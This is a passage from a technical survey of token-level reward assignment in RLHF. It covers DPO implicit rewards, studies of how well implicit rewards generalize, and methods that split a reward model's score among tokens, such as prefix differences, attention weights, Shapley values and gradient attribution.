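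With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards. The best model's probabilities supply only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because they add up to 1 in each state, which leaves $n$ unknowns. The two-token example has three states with two possible tokens in each, so it has six rewards. The best model's probabilities supply three independent numbers about them. Perfect comparisons also supply three, the differences among the total rewards of the four possible responses. Observing the best model's probabilities would therefore reveal no more about the token rewards than asking the judge for more comparisons.

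If an agent has no entropy bonus or KL penalty, we can infer even less about its reward from its behavior. When it always takes the best action, we learn only which action is best, and a constant reward would make any behavior optimal. A regularized agent's action probabilities also depend on how much better one action is than another, so the rewards that fit them can differ only by shaping.

Cao and colleagues find ways to remove most of this ambiguity. Observing two agents with the same reward but different discount rates, or sufficiently different transitions, can determine the reward up to a constant. Text generation offers little of this variety, because adding a token always has the same effect. Another of their results covers processes that run for a fixed number of steps with a reward that doesn't change over time. It requires, among other things, that the process can return to its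 starting state. Otherwise, we can add a constant to the reward for every action in that state without affecting any decision. Text fails this condition because it never returns to an earlier state.

Recent work finds the same limit in more general settings. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to continuous states and actions, and shows that behavior also can't reveal the rewards of actions the optimal policy never takes. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the basic result to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for economic models of people's choices over time. It concludes that narrowing down the reward further requires either a restriction on its form or a normalization, which is a rule that picks one reward from each equivalent set.

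Researchers have used different rules to select one reward from a set of equivalent ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that its normalization selects a unique reward, and *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects one by least squares.

### DPO's choice of reward

DPO has a normalization too. With the KL penalty in place of the entropy bonus and no discounting, the formula from Cao and colleagues becomes

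$$r(s_h,a_h) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_h \mid s_h)} + v(s_h) - v(s_{h+1})$$

where $v$ is any function of the state that is zero at the end. Setting $v$ to zero everywhere gives the log-ratio reward. DPO therefore picks the one reward under which every state has a soft value of zero.

One advantage of the DPO reward is that a model that maximizes only the next token's reward minus its penalty still makes the best choice, because no state has a higher value than another. In the two-token example, this model picks A first with probability 81%, as the best model does. It picks A 73% of the time with the equal split, and 50% with all the reward on the last token. Cao and colleagues notice the same property in a popular family of inverse reinforcement learning methods, which they describe as tacitly assuming a myopic agent.

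The DPO values are also the same whichever reward in the equivalent set we start from, because shaping changes the rewards and the soft values together, and the changes cancel in the advantage. If "blame" means the drop in the best achievable future reward, net of penalties, then perfect comparisons determine it once we fix $\beta$ and the reference model.

But that is only one meaning of blame, and the DPO reward depends on the reference model as well as the judge. Suppose the reference model in the two-token example writes A after a first A 99% of the time, instead of half the time. The judge's preferences stay the same, and AA still earns its 2 points at the last token, but the DPO reward for the second A falls from 0.566 to 0.009. The reference model would almost certainly have written that A anyway, so choosing it barely improves the prospects of a good answer. A token can therefore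 be essential to a good answer and still receive a log-ratio near zero.

*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the log-ratio as marking each token's contribution and uses it to select the tokens on which to train another model. The paper proves that the log-ratios add up to the response's reward minus a constant. All the alternative token rewards do too, each with its own constant, so the proof doesn't establish that the log-ratio is the true contribution.

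Whether the ambiguity matters depends on how the reward is used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes this point about random rewards. Comparisons of expected totals can identify only each reward's average, but most uses need only the average. Someone who wants the best model can likewise ignore shaping if training reaches that model. But shaping matters for highlighting the wrong word in a summary, because the highlighted word changes with the normalization.

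### Responses that the data don't cover

The DPO normalization determines the token rewards only when comparisons cover all the responses. Suppose the training set for the two-token example contains only comparisons of AA with BA. A model can fit them perfectly by picking A first 88% of the time and leaving the second token at its reference probabilities. The first A then gets a reward of 0.566 and the first B gets −1.434, which differ by the required 2. The second token gets a reward of 0 whether it is A or B, so AA and AB have the same total, although the judge would strongly prefer AA.

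Real datasets leave far larger gaps. Because responses diverge so early, most prefixes in the training data occur only once, each followed by just one of the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary. The log-ratios of all the other tokens depend on how the softmax redistributes probability and how the network generalizes from other text. Since a language model gives every token some probability, infinite data could in theory constrain every token's reward, but finite data hardly constrain the rewards of tokens that almost never appear.

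Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the training data determines how well the log-ratio measures a token's contribution. They also present a theorem that a reward DPO learns from a random subset of a dataset is, on average, no higher than the one it would learn from the whole dataset. The proof assumes that the models trained on different subsets average out to the full-data model. Unbiased sampling doesn't guarantee this, because training isn't a linear function of the data. Even if the theorem holds, it applies to preferred and rejected responses alike, so it doesn't establish which of them ranks higher.

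### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

The easiest way to test a DPO reward is to add it up over each response in a new pair and check whether the preferred response gets the higher total. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) did this on a large scale in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They compared the implicit reward, which is the response's log-ratio under a DPO model, with an explicit reward model like the one in the standard pipeline. Both started from the same language models (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B) and were trained on the same comparisons.

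In the main experiment, they trained on one of three datasets: UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 judged, or Chatbot Arena or HH-RLHF, which people judged. They then tested on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets. The two kinds of reward were about equally accurate on the held-out pairs, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of the runs, but the explicit model was ahead in over 90% of the runs on the other datasets. Across all the settings with a distribution shift, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

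The gap on unfamiliar data appeared even where the models had done equally well on familiar data. These are the accuracies after training on HH-RLHF:

| Base model | Familiar data, implicit | Familiar data, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 70.8% | 70.8% | 59.7% | 64.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 75.3% | 71.7% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.7% | 72.3% | 63.2% | 68.1% |

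Lin and colleagues then used Gemma-2B to test shifts in prompts and responses separately. To shift the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To shift the responses, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had a Llama 3 model answer them. The implicit reward did worse in both cases.

The weaker implicit reward also led to smaller gains in further training. In iterative DPO, a model writes several responses to each new prompt, then trains on the pair with the highest and lowest rewards. After ordinary DPO, Gemma-2B won 10.1% of comparisons against GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval benchmark. Two rounds of iterative DPO raised this to 13.9% with the explicit reward and 11.1% with the implicit reward.

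None of these experiments scored individual tokens, but if the summed token rewards rank a pair of responses in the wrong order, at least some of those token rewards must be wrong.

### Synonyms and the softmax

The implicit reward generalizes worse than an explicit reward model, even with the same network, loss and data. One common explanation is that a DPO model has the harder job of learning to write good responses, while an explicit reward model only has to recognize them.

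Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) reject this explanation in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They prove that a model's log-ratios can separate correct from incorrect responses by a margin $\delta$ even if the total probability of correct responses grows by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With a margin of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained model could rank answers perfectly and still produce a correct answer less than once in 40 million attempts.

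They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. Pythia-1B didn't generate a single valid route, but its implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new examples, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%.

Razin and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on how one training step changes the reward of a response outside the training data. They simplify the analysis by freezing the network's hidden representations, the internal vectors that summarize the text so far. For an explicit reward model, the change in reward depends only on these vectors. The unseen response's reward rises if its vector is more similar to the preferred response's vector than to the rejected one's, even if it shares no words with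 either response.

The change in a token's implicit reward also depends on which tokens the responses contain. Suppose a model answers a question with "Yes" 50% of the time, "Sure" 40% and "No" 10%, and a training record prefers "Yes" to "No". With the representations frozen, a DPO step raises the logit of "Yes", lowers that of "No" by the same amount, and leaves that of "Sure" unchanged. "Yes" gains more probability than "No" loses, so "Sure" must lose some too, because the probabilities add up to 1. For a small step, the log-probabilities change in the proportions +0.6 for "Yes", −1.4 for "No" and −0.4 for "Sure". The implicit reward of "Sure" therefore falls, even though "Sure" expresses the same agreement as "Yes".

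A rare answer such as "Nope", also absent from the record, would move by the same −0.4 as "Sure". The difference between them never changes, so DPO does not teach the model which is better. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that, with frozen representations and one-token responses, the implicit reward stays at 50% accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens however long training continues. The explicit reward model can still rank these pairs correctly if the hidden vectors separate good answers from bad ones.

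These assumptions are strong, so the researchers also ran experiments in which the whole network could change. They took prompts asking whether a model agreed with a statement, wrote four responses that agreed and four that disagreed, and trained small models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of reward ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrased responses to new prompts, the explicit models kept 100% accuracy, while the implicit reward fell to 1.9% because it consistently preferred the wrong responses. This can happen with longer responses because each token in a paraphrase interacts with every token in the training pair, and for near-synonyms the interaction tends to be negative.

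The effect was smaller in a more realistic setting. Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French or Spanish. Explicit reward models averaged 66.5% accuracy on these versions, and implicit ones averaged 60.2%. When the models were trained on mathematics problems instead, the explicit ones reached 98.8% accuracy on a second set of mathematics problems and the implicit ones 51.5%.

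The researchers also tested whether the implicit reward does worse because it uses the hidden vectors of unfinished text. This doesn't seem to be the cause, since explicit reward models trained on the vectors of all the intermediate tokens kept their advantage. Removing the reference model from the implicit reward didn't close the gap either. The weakness appears to come from computing a reward from next-token probabilities.

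The study covers only complete responses, but the mechanism it describes works token by token, so it probably affects token rewards too. A DPO model that has learned to penalize "59" in the Moon landing answer may not penalize "the year before 1960", or may even have raised that phrase's reward while lowering the reward of "59".

### Cases where DPO models rank well

The implicit reward can be more accurate than an explicit one. When Razin and colleagues trained on general chat and tested on mathematics and code, the implicit reward reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for the explicit models. They don't have an explanation for this and leave the question to future work. When they trained on mathematics and tested on chat and code, both were close to guessing.

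Lin and colleagues report mixed results on the same question. They used RewardBench, a collection of difficult comparisons that includes a reasoning category. After Gemma-2B trained on Chatbot Arena, its implicit reward scored 73.6% on reasoning and the explicit model 62.0%. After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward scored 71.7% and the explicit model 83.0%. Razin and colleagues also used UltraFeedback, but found that the implicit reward did better on mathematics and code. On the UltraFeedback test set, they report a gap of more than 10 points, where Lin and colleagues found at most 3. The two studies used different models and training settings, so the size of the implicit reward's disadvantage, and sometimes its direction, seems to depend on details that neither study isolates.

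Rafailov and colleagues cite other favorable evidence. DPO models did well as classifiers on the reasoning part of RewardBench when it first appeared. V-STaR uses a DPO model to choose among several solutions written by another model, which they suggest limits the damage from errors in the reward. The DPO model scores only solutions that the other model would plausibly write, while a wide beam search favors text that the reward overrates.

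Over-optimization also occurs with explicit rewards. In an appendix to *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues repeat their beam search on a summarization model trained with PPO. Two beams improved its win rate and shortened its summaries. With more beams, the win rate fell and the summaries became much longer, and this happened at fewer beams than with DPO. The DPO and PPO experiments used different base models, so they don't show which reward is easier to exploit.

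Good ranking of whole responses is also weaker evidence about single tokens than bad ranking, because errors at different tokens can cancel in the total. The Hamiltonian cycle task would allow a direct check of the token rewards, since an invalid route must at some point jump between two unconnected points, and a useful token reward should drop there. Razin and colleagues scored only whole routes, so the 99.3% accuracy doesn't show whether the model located the bad step.

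## Dividing a reward model's score among tokens

Token rewards can also come from an ordinary trained reward model. In reward redistribution, the model gives a response one score and a rule splits that score among the tokens, so that PPO receives a reward at every step instead of one large reward at the end. As with the DPO reward, the comparisons don't determine which split is right. But some rules work better for training than others, and some can make the language model's responses worse.

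### Return decomposition in RUDDER

The idea comes from reinforcement learning in games, where a reward may arrive long after the action that led to it. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network to predict, at every step, the total reward for the episode. Each action then receives the change in the prediction as its reward. If the prediction rises from 20 to 50 points when a bowler releases the ball, the release receives a reward of 30.

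"RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards" proves that the best redistribution gives each action the difference between two successive Q-values. These Q-values measure expected future reward under the agent's current behavior, with no KL penalty. The expected redistributed reward after each step is then zero, so the agent can judge an action by its immediate reward alone. For text, this difference is the change in value that each token causes, which has the same form as the log-ratio reward of an ideal DPO model.

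On 52 Atari games, PPO with redistribution learned faster than PPO alone in 32 and finished with higher scores in 29. The benefit was clearest in games with long delays, such as Bowling. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) lists several successors, including a uniform split that gives every step the same share. Studies of language models often use the uniform split as a baseline.

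### Score differences between prefixes

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, apply the same idea with an existing reward model in place of the trained predictor. The reward of token $h$ is the change in score when the response grows by that token:

$$\tilde r_h = r(x, y_{\le h}) - r(x, y_{<h})$$

Scoring every prefix takes almost no extra computation, because the reward model already produces a hidden vector at every token. Applying the model's last layer to all of these vectors gives the scores in one pass.

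An earlier version of the paper, *Redistributing Token-Level Rewards from Sequence-Level Feedback*, illustrates this with the question "Was Walt Disney the original creator of Mickey Mouse?" The reward model gives the response "Yes, Walter Elias Disney was indeed the original creator of Mickey Mouse" a score of 0.8. "Yes" receives 0.40, "Walter", "Disney" and "creator" receive 0.10 each, and the other nine tokens receive between −0.02 and 0.05.

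In general, the differences add up to the response's score minus the score of the prompt alone. The Disney example therefore assumes that the prompt alone scores zero. Subtracting the prompt's score is harmless because it is the same for all responses to that prompt.

Each of these rewards depends only on the current state and the token chosen, because the state in the token-level decision process is the whole text so far. This makes it possible to treat prefix differences as potential-based shaping. Li and colleagues describe the rewards as non-Markovian, meaning that they depend on more than the current state and action, because each one involves the previous prefix, but the state already contains that prefix.

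### What shaping changes for the critic

Let the potential $\Phi(s)$ be the reward model's score for an unfinished response, and zero once the response has ended. Adding the change in $\Phi$ to PPO's usual rewards, which are zero until the last token, gives exactly the prefix differences. Li and colleagues correctly conclude that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

The same algebra leads to a stronger conclusion about PPO. Suppose the critic's estimates are $V$ under the usual rewards $r_h$. The corresponding estimates under the new rewards are $V' = V - \Phi$, because prefix differences have already paid out $\Phi$ by the time the model reaches a state. The residual at each token is then

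$$\tilde r_h + V'(s_{h+1}) - V'(s_h) = r_h + V(s_{h+1}) - V(s_h)$$

All the potentials cancel, which leaves these residuals unchanged. PPO computes its advantages from them, so the advantages are also unchanged for any $\lambda$. This holds only if there is no discounting or the shaping term includes the discount.

In the Moon landing example, the critic estimated 1.5 just before "59" and −1 just after it, which gave a residual of −2.5. Suppose the reward model scores the prefix ending just before "59" at 0.8 and the prefix that includes it at −1.2. The difference gives "59" a reward of −2. The shifted critic estimates 0.7 before the token and 0.2 after it, so the residual is −2 + 0.2 − 0.7, which is again −2.5.

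Any improvement must therefore come from making it easier for the critic to learn values. With an untrained critic that outputs zero everywhere, prefix differences immediately produce a residual of −2 at "59", while the usual rewards produce a residual only at the end. But a critic whose initial estimates were the prefix scores would produce the same residual at "59" under the usual rewards. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* did something close to this by initializing its critic from the reward model's parameters. Redistribution probably helps less in such a pipeline.

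The prefix scores can also be poor. With $\lambda = 1$, they act only as a baseline, which affects the noise in the updates but not their average direction. With a smaller $\lambda$, an inaccurate critic biases the updates, and prefix scores can reduce or increase this bias.

Li and colleagues also tried their rewards with RLOO, an algorithm that has no critic and compares each response with other responses to the same prompt. If RLOO credits every token with the total reward, redistribution should change nothing, since the prompt's score cancels in the comparison. If it credits each token only with the rewards from that point on, the prefix score again serves as a baseline, and the average update is the same as in the first case.

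### Scores for unfinished responses

The ideal potential for a prefix is the average final score of its continuations. Arjona-Medina and colleagues trained their network to predict the final total at every step, so its predictions are trained to approximate this average. A standard reward model is trained only to score complete responses. It might give "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 19" a low score because the sentence is unfinished, and then reward any token that completes it, whether or not the date is right.

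Li and colleagues argue that the reward model naturally provides a running evaluation because it can output a score at each token. That doesn't follow, because the model wasn't trained to make forecasts from partial responses. The Disney question is also a favorable case because "Yes" is already a complete answer, while the first word of most responses gives the reward model very little information.

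Prediction errors also turn directly into rewards. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that this can happen with networks that predict the total afresh at each step. If the true expectation stays the same but the prediction moves from 0.6 to 0.9, the action receives a spurious reward of 0.3. They prefer a network with memory because its errors tend to be similar from one step to the next and so cancel when consecutive predictions are subtracted.

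Li and colleagues tested how much accuracy matters by adding random noise to the token rewards and subtracting the total noise from the last token's reward. Training with these noisy rewards still outperformed training with the usual rewards, even when the noise was as large as the normal spread of rewards within a response. This supports their claim that the redistribution needn't be optimal, but it also makes it harder to attribute the improvement to precise token rewards. Sampling many continuations of each prefix and comparing their average final score with the prefix score would test the accuracy of the token rewards more directly.

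### Attention weights and Shapley values

Some methods avoid prefix scores and analyze the complete response instead. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the reward model's attention weights. At each layer, the model updates a token's vector by taking a weighted average over the tokens it can look at. Chan and colleagues take the last layer's weights at the position where the model computes its score, average them over the attention heads, and rescale them to add up to 1 over the response. With these weights written $\alpha_h$, the reward is

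$$r_h = c\,\alpha_h\, r(x,y) + (1-c)\,\mathbb{1}[h=H]\; r(x,y)$$

where $c$ is the share of the score to redistribute and the rest stays on the last token. Suppose the Moon landing answer scores −1, $c$ is 1, and the weights are 0.3 on "59" and 0.1 on "Armstrong". The rewards are −0.3 and −0.1. The astronaut's name is correct but still gets a penalty, because attention weights are never negative and every token's reward has the same sign as the total. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

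*SCAR* allows rewards of both signs by using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players are pieces of the response, which may be tokens, phrases or sentences. To find the value $v(S)$ of a set of pieces, the method replaces the others with blanks and runs the reward model. A piece's reward is the average change in score when it joins, taken over all the orders in which the $N$ pieces could arrive:

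$$\mathrm{SV}_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

As a small example, suppose a reward model for movie reviews gives these scores:

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| (blank) | 0 |
| not | −0.5 |
| bad | −2 |
| good | 2 |
| not bad | 1 |
| not good | −1 |

In "not bad", the word "not" changes the score by −0.5 if it is added first and by +3 if it is added after "bad", so its Shapley value is the average, 1.25. "Bad" changes the score by −2 if it is added first and by +1.5 if it is added after "not", which averages −0.25. The two values add up to 1, the score of the whole review. Prefix differences would give −0.5 to "not" and +1.5 to "bad".

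In the paper's example, a review first calls some scenes "disturbing to sit through" and later describes "a deeply powerful and moving story". The first phrase receives a total of −3.2, while "moving" receives 4.0. Attention weights place most of the credit near the end of the review, including a large share on the final period.

An exact calculation needs a score for each of the $2^N$ subsets. *SCAR* needs fewer scores because it groups tokens into phrases or sentences and uses Owen values, which treat the other groups as indivisible blocks. The number of scores then grows with the square of $N$. *SCAR* assigns a phrase's reward to the phrase's last token.

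The reward model's scores may be unreliable for responses with blanks, as they may be for unfinished responses, because it was never trained on text with missing pieces. *SCAR* lists its reliance on scores for partial responses as a limitation, and suggests that filling the blanks with samples from the language model would be better in principle. It also notes that the method may not suit rewards that only check a final answer.

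### When later tokens determine earlier rewards

Chan and colleagues, like *SCAR*, state that their rewards preserve the optimal policy and attribute this to potential-based shaping. The optimal policy is preserved in one sense, because each response keeps its total reward and so the model with the highest average total stays the same.

But these rewards aren't potential-based shaping. A shaping reward depends only on the text up to and including the token, whereas a Shapley value can also depend on the tokens that follow. In the movie review example, the Shapley value of "not" is 1.25 if "bad" follows and −1.75 if "good" follows.

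Chan and colleagues' proof has a similar problem, because their potential contains the score and attention weights of the finished response, which an unfinished prefix doesn't determine. They have the current model complete the text from each state, which gives a unique result if the model always picks its most likely token. But when training samples a different token, the completion from the state before that token differs from the completion from the state after it, and the change in potential no longer equals the attention reward. They suggest averaging over completions when the model samples, but that average isn't the reward PPO receives for the completion it sampled.

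The distinction affects training because PPO credits each token only with the rewards from that token onward. This is normally harmless, since a token can't affect rewards that the model has already received. Here it can. The term that PPO leaves out of the average update for token $h$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla \log \pi(a_h \mid s_h) \sum_{j<h} r_j(y)\Big]$$

This is zero when the earlier rewards depend only on earlier text. If they also depend on the current token or later ones, it is generally nonzero, which biases the update.

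In the movie review example, suppose the model has written "not" and has to choose the next word. The Shapley reward is −0.25 for "bad" and 0.75 for "good" (the average of 2 and −0.5). PPO therefore pushes the model toward "not good", which scores −1, and away from "not bad", which scores 1. A perfect critic doesn't help, because it subtracts the same value from both choices. If only a share $c$ of the score is redistributed and the rest stays on the last token, the reward for "bad" exceeds the reward for "good" by $2 - 3c$, so PPO pushes in the right direction as long as $c$ is below two-thirds.

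The uniform split has a milder version of the problem. In the earlier two-token example, each token of AA would receive 1 and each token of AB would receive 0. In PPO, the two choices after a first A would then differ in reward by 1 instead of 2. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model would produce a second A 73% of the time instead of the optimal 88%. In a longer response, the last token receives only a small part of the score but its full KL penalty, so later tokens stay too close to the reference model.

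Crediting every token with the response's total reward would remove the bias, but the redistribution would then have no effect, because the total is the original score.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues anticipated part of this in 2018, when they warned that using later steps to determine an action's contribution can produce non-Markovian rewards with high variance. They preferred differences between predictions for that reason. Chan and colleagues conclude from their proof that there could be no downside for the optimal policy. However, their proposition and the theorem in *SCAR* compare optimal policies and don't establish that PPO's updates lead to them. The size of the bias in real training has to be measured, and the good results of both methods suggest that it is often tolerable.

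### Sentence shares, then token shares

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, question whether finer rewards are better. People tend to judge whether a claim is correct or an instruction was followed, which is closer to judging a sentence than a token. The researchers argue that when the reward model is noisy, splitting its score very finely can amplify the noise. Their method first divides the score among sentences, then makes smaller adjustments within each sentence.

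To measure a sentence's importance, the method replaces it with several variants and records how the score and the sentence's embedding change. An embedding is a vector that represents the sentence's meaning. A regularized linear regression then finds an influence vector $v_i$ that predicts the change in score from the change in embedding. The shares come from Nash bargaining, a theory of how parties divide a fixed sum. The method solves for positive coefficients $b_i$ such that

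$$u_i = \Big\langle v_i, \sum_j b_j v_j \Big\rangle, \qquad u_i b_i = 1, \qquad r_i = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}\, r(x,y)$$

and $r_i$ is the sentence's reward. A small network then assigns each token a positive number $k_{i,t}$, and the token receives $r_i$ times its share of these numbers within the sentence. The network learns during reinforcement learning, without token labels. The numbers are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over ways to divide a whole, and the shares are its average.

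For example, suppose a response scores 1.5 and has two sentences whose influence vectors are perpendicular, with lengths 2 and 1. The solution is $b = (0.5, 1)$ and $u = (2, 1)$, so the sentences receive 1.0 and 0.5. If the network outputs 6, 1, 2 and 1 for the first sentence's four tokens, those tokens receive 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1.

All the shares are positive, so every sentence in a response with a negative score gets a negative reward, including the good ones. Attention weights have the same restriction.

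In practice, Chen and colleagues use the decomposition to scale the response's advantage at each token, within limits, instead of passing the rewards to PPO. This avoids discarding earlier rewards. But the scaling depends on the sampled text, so the updates no longer average to the gradient of the original objective. The limits presumably keep this distortion small. Chen and colleagues report more stable training and competitive alignment across several datasets, rather than a higher final score.

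### Results with PPO

The first results for language models came from small experiments. Chan and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J to summarize Reddit posts, and OpenLLaMA-7B to answer as a helpful assistant. *SCAR* used the same kinds of task, with a smaller model, Pythia-1B, for the summaries. Both compared their rewards with a single reward at the end and a uniform split:

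| Study and task | Reward at end | Uniform split | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Chan and colleagues, summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Chan and colleagues, dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |
| SCAR, reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| SCAR, summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| SCAR, dialogue | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

The figures are average reward model scores, which Chan and colleagues measured during training and *SCAR* measured on test prompts. They aren't comparable between the two studies. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, the uniform split did worse than a single reward on reviews and better on dialogues. *SCAR* used their code and found the opposite on both. Training details can therefore shift the score by nearly a point in either direction, and only *SCAR*'s gains on reviews and summaries are clearly larger than that.

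In dialogue, an automatic judge preferred responses from attention-based training to those from standard PPO 69% of the time. Judges preferred *SCAR*'s output to that of standard PPO in 61% of summaries and 56% of dialogues. Shapley values took a lot of computation. When *SCAR* divided the reward among single tokens, it gained less reward per hour of computing than attention weights did, but when it used phrases, it gained more than any baseline.

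Some of the benefit seems to come from spreading the reward across tokens, however it is divided. When Chan and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write longer reviews, standard PPO became unstable and often lost a good policy after finding it. All the denser rewards stayed stable, including the uniform split, which contains no information about individual tokens. They also found that attention rewards greatly reduced the critic's training loss, which they attribute to less noisy targets. This fits the idea that redistribution mainly helps the critic. But the critic also has less left to predict once part of the score has been given, so its loss could fall without its estimates improving.

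Li and colleagues tested prefix differences on larger and newer base models, and asked GPT-4 to compare the results with the model before reinforcement learning. The table gives the reward model's score and GPT-4's wins and losses, with ties making up the rest:

| Base model and task | Score, PPO | Score, prefix differences | Wins / losses, PPO | Wins / losses, prefix differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
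| LLaMA-7B, questions | 1.46 | 3.48 | 33.5% / 31.5% | 59.5% / 20.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B, questions | 3.97 | 5.63 | 38.0% / 25.5% | 44.5% / 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, questions | 4.16 | 4.50 | 28.5% / 22.0% | 33.5% / 28.5% |
| LLaMA-7B, summaries | 0.218 | 0.222 | 56.5% / 41.5% | 65.5% / 32.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B, summaries | 1.88 | 1.99 | 79.0% / 19.5% | 78.5% / 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, summaries | 0.62 | 1.67 | 61.5% / 30.5% | 67.0% / 23.0% |

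Raising the reward model's score, which training optimizes, didn't always produce better responses. The score rose in all six cases, but the margin of wins over losses grew clearly in only three and barely changed or shrank in the others. On questions with LLaMA3-8B, prefix differences produced more wins but also more losses.

Dividing the reward by attention weights did worse than standard PPO in Li and colleagues' question-answering tests, scoring −0.43 against 1.46 on LLaMA-7B. Li and colleagues suggest that attention doesn't capture the true contributions of tokens. Bias from later tokens could also explain the result, and we can't distinguish the two explanations from this result alone.

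### Gradient attribution from a process reward

*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, CVPR 2026) starts from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. These scores are much finer than a single score for the whole response, so the method only has to identify which tokens within a step matter most.

A token's influence is the change in the step's score $R_s$ when a neutral "null" token replaces it. Measuring this directly would take one run of the reward model per token. Wu and colleagues estimate all the influences at once from the gradient of the score with respect to each token's embedding $e_h$:

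$$I_h \approx \nabla_{e_h} R_s \cdot (e_h - e_\varnothing)$$

With a gradient of (0.5, −1) and an embedding difference of (0.4, 0.8), the influence is 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6. The estimate assumes that the score changes along a straight line between the two embeddings, which is only roughly true of a neural network. The token's reward is then

$$r_h = R_s + \eta\, \frac{|I_h|}{\sum_j |I_j|}\, R_s$$

where the sum covers the tokens in the step and $\eta$ is 0.5 by default. Suppose a step of four tokens scores −0.8 and their influences are −0.6, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1. The rewards are −1.04, −0.88, −0.84 and −0.84.

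These rewards add up to −3.6, which is 4.5 times the step's score, because every token receives the full score plus a bonus or extra penalty. The formula therefore doesn't redistribute the score in the strict sense, and the arguments about preserving the optimum don't apply. It also ignores the sign of each token's influence, so the second token in the example gets the second-largest penalty even though it raised the score.

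Wu and colleagues use these rewards with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and computes each response's advantage by comparing its reward with the group average. They add each token's reward to the advantage of its response. A token therefore gets no credit for the process rewards of later steps, except indirectly through the correctness of the final answer. This avoids the problem of omitted earlier rewards, but it favors steps that score well immediately over steps that prepare for later ones.

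In the reported results, the method achieved higher average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks than GRPO using only the correctness of the final answer. Accuracy rose from 48.0% to 53.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 26.4% to 35.8% for LLaMA3.2-3B-Instruct, and from 50.4% to 57.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The method beat GRPO on all 40 combinations of model and benchmark, including those with five image benchmarks.

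Part of the improvement comes from the process reward model, which the GRPO baseline didn't have. Wu and colleagues separate this effect from that of token weighting, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Giving every token its step's score raised average accuracy from 48.0% to 50.6%, and weighting the tokens within each step raised it to 53.8%. With a weaker process reward model, the full method reached only 50.0%.

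The token weights are also sensitive to the choice of null token. The 53.8% came from using a padding token, while the token that marks the end of a chat turn gave 50.3%, slightly less than using no token weights. Wu and colleagues explain that the end-of-turn token signals a finished response, which affects the process reward model's scores.

Accuracy fell to 52.6% when Wu and colleagues kept the sign of the influence. Keeping the sign should have helped if the improvement came from finding the tokens responsible for an error, because a correct token in a bad step would then escape the extra penalty. Wu and colleagues suggest that positive and negative terms don't balance within a step. The result may also mean that the weights identify which tokens matter to the score more reliably than whether those tokens were good or bad.

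## Reward models trained to score tokens or segments

A reward model trained only on complete responses may score unfinished ones inaccurately, so dividing its score among tokens or segments afterward is less reliable. To avoid this, some researchers train the model to score each token or short segment, using the same comparisons of whole responses.

### From unit scores to one verdict

These models share a common form. A network gives a score $r(s_t,a_t)$ to each of the $T$ units in a response, a fixed aggregation rule $f$ turns the scores into one number, and training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to that number:

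$$e(x,y) = f\big(r(s_1,a_1),\dots,r(s_T,a_T)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(e(x,y_w) - e(x,y_l)\big)$$

If $f$ is the sum and the units are tokens, this is the token-level Bradley-Terry model.

As with other token rewards learned from comparisons, the loss doesn't determine how to divide credit among the tokens or segments, so the network could put the entire score on the last one. Generalization may make this less likely, because the network uses the same parameters for every token and record.

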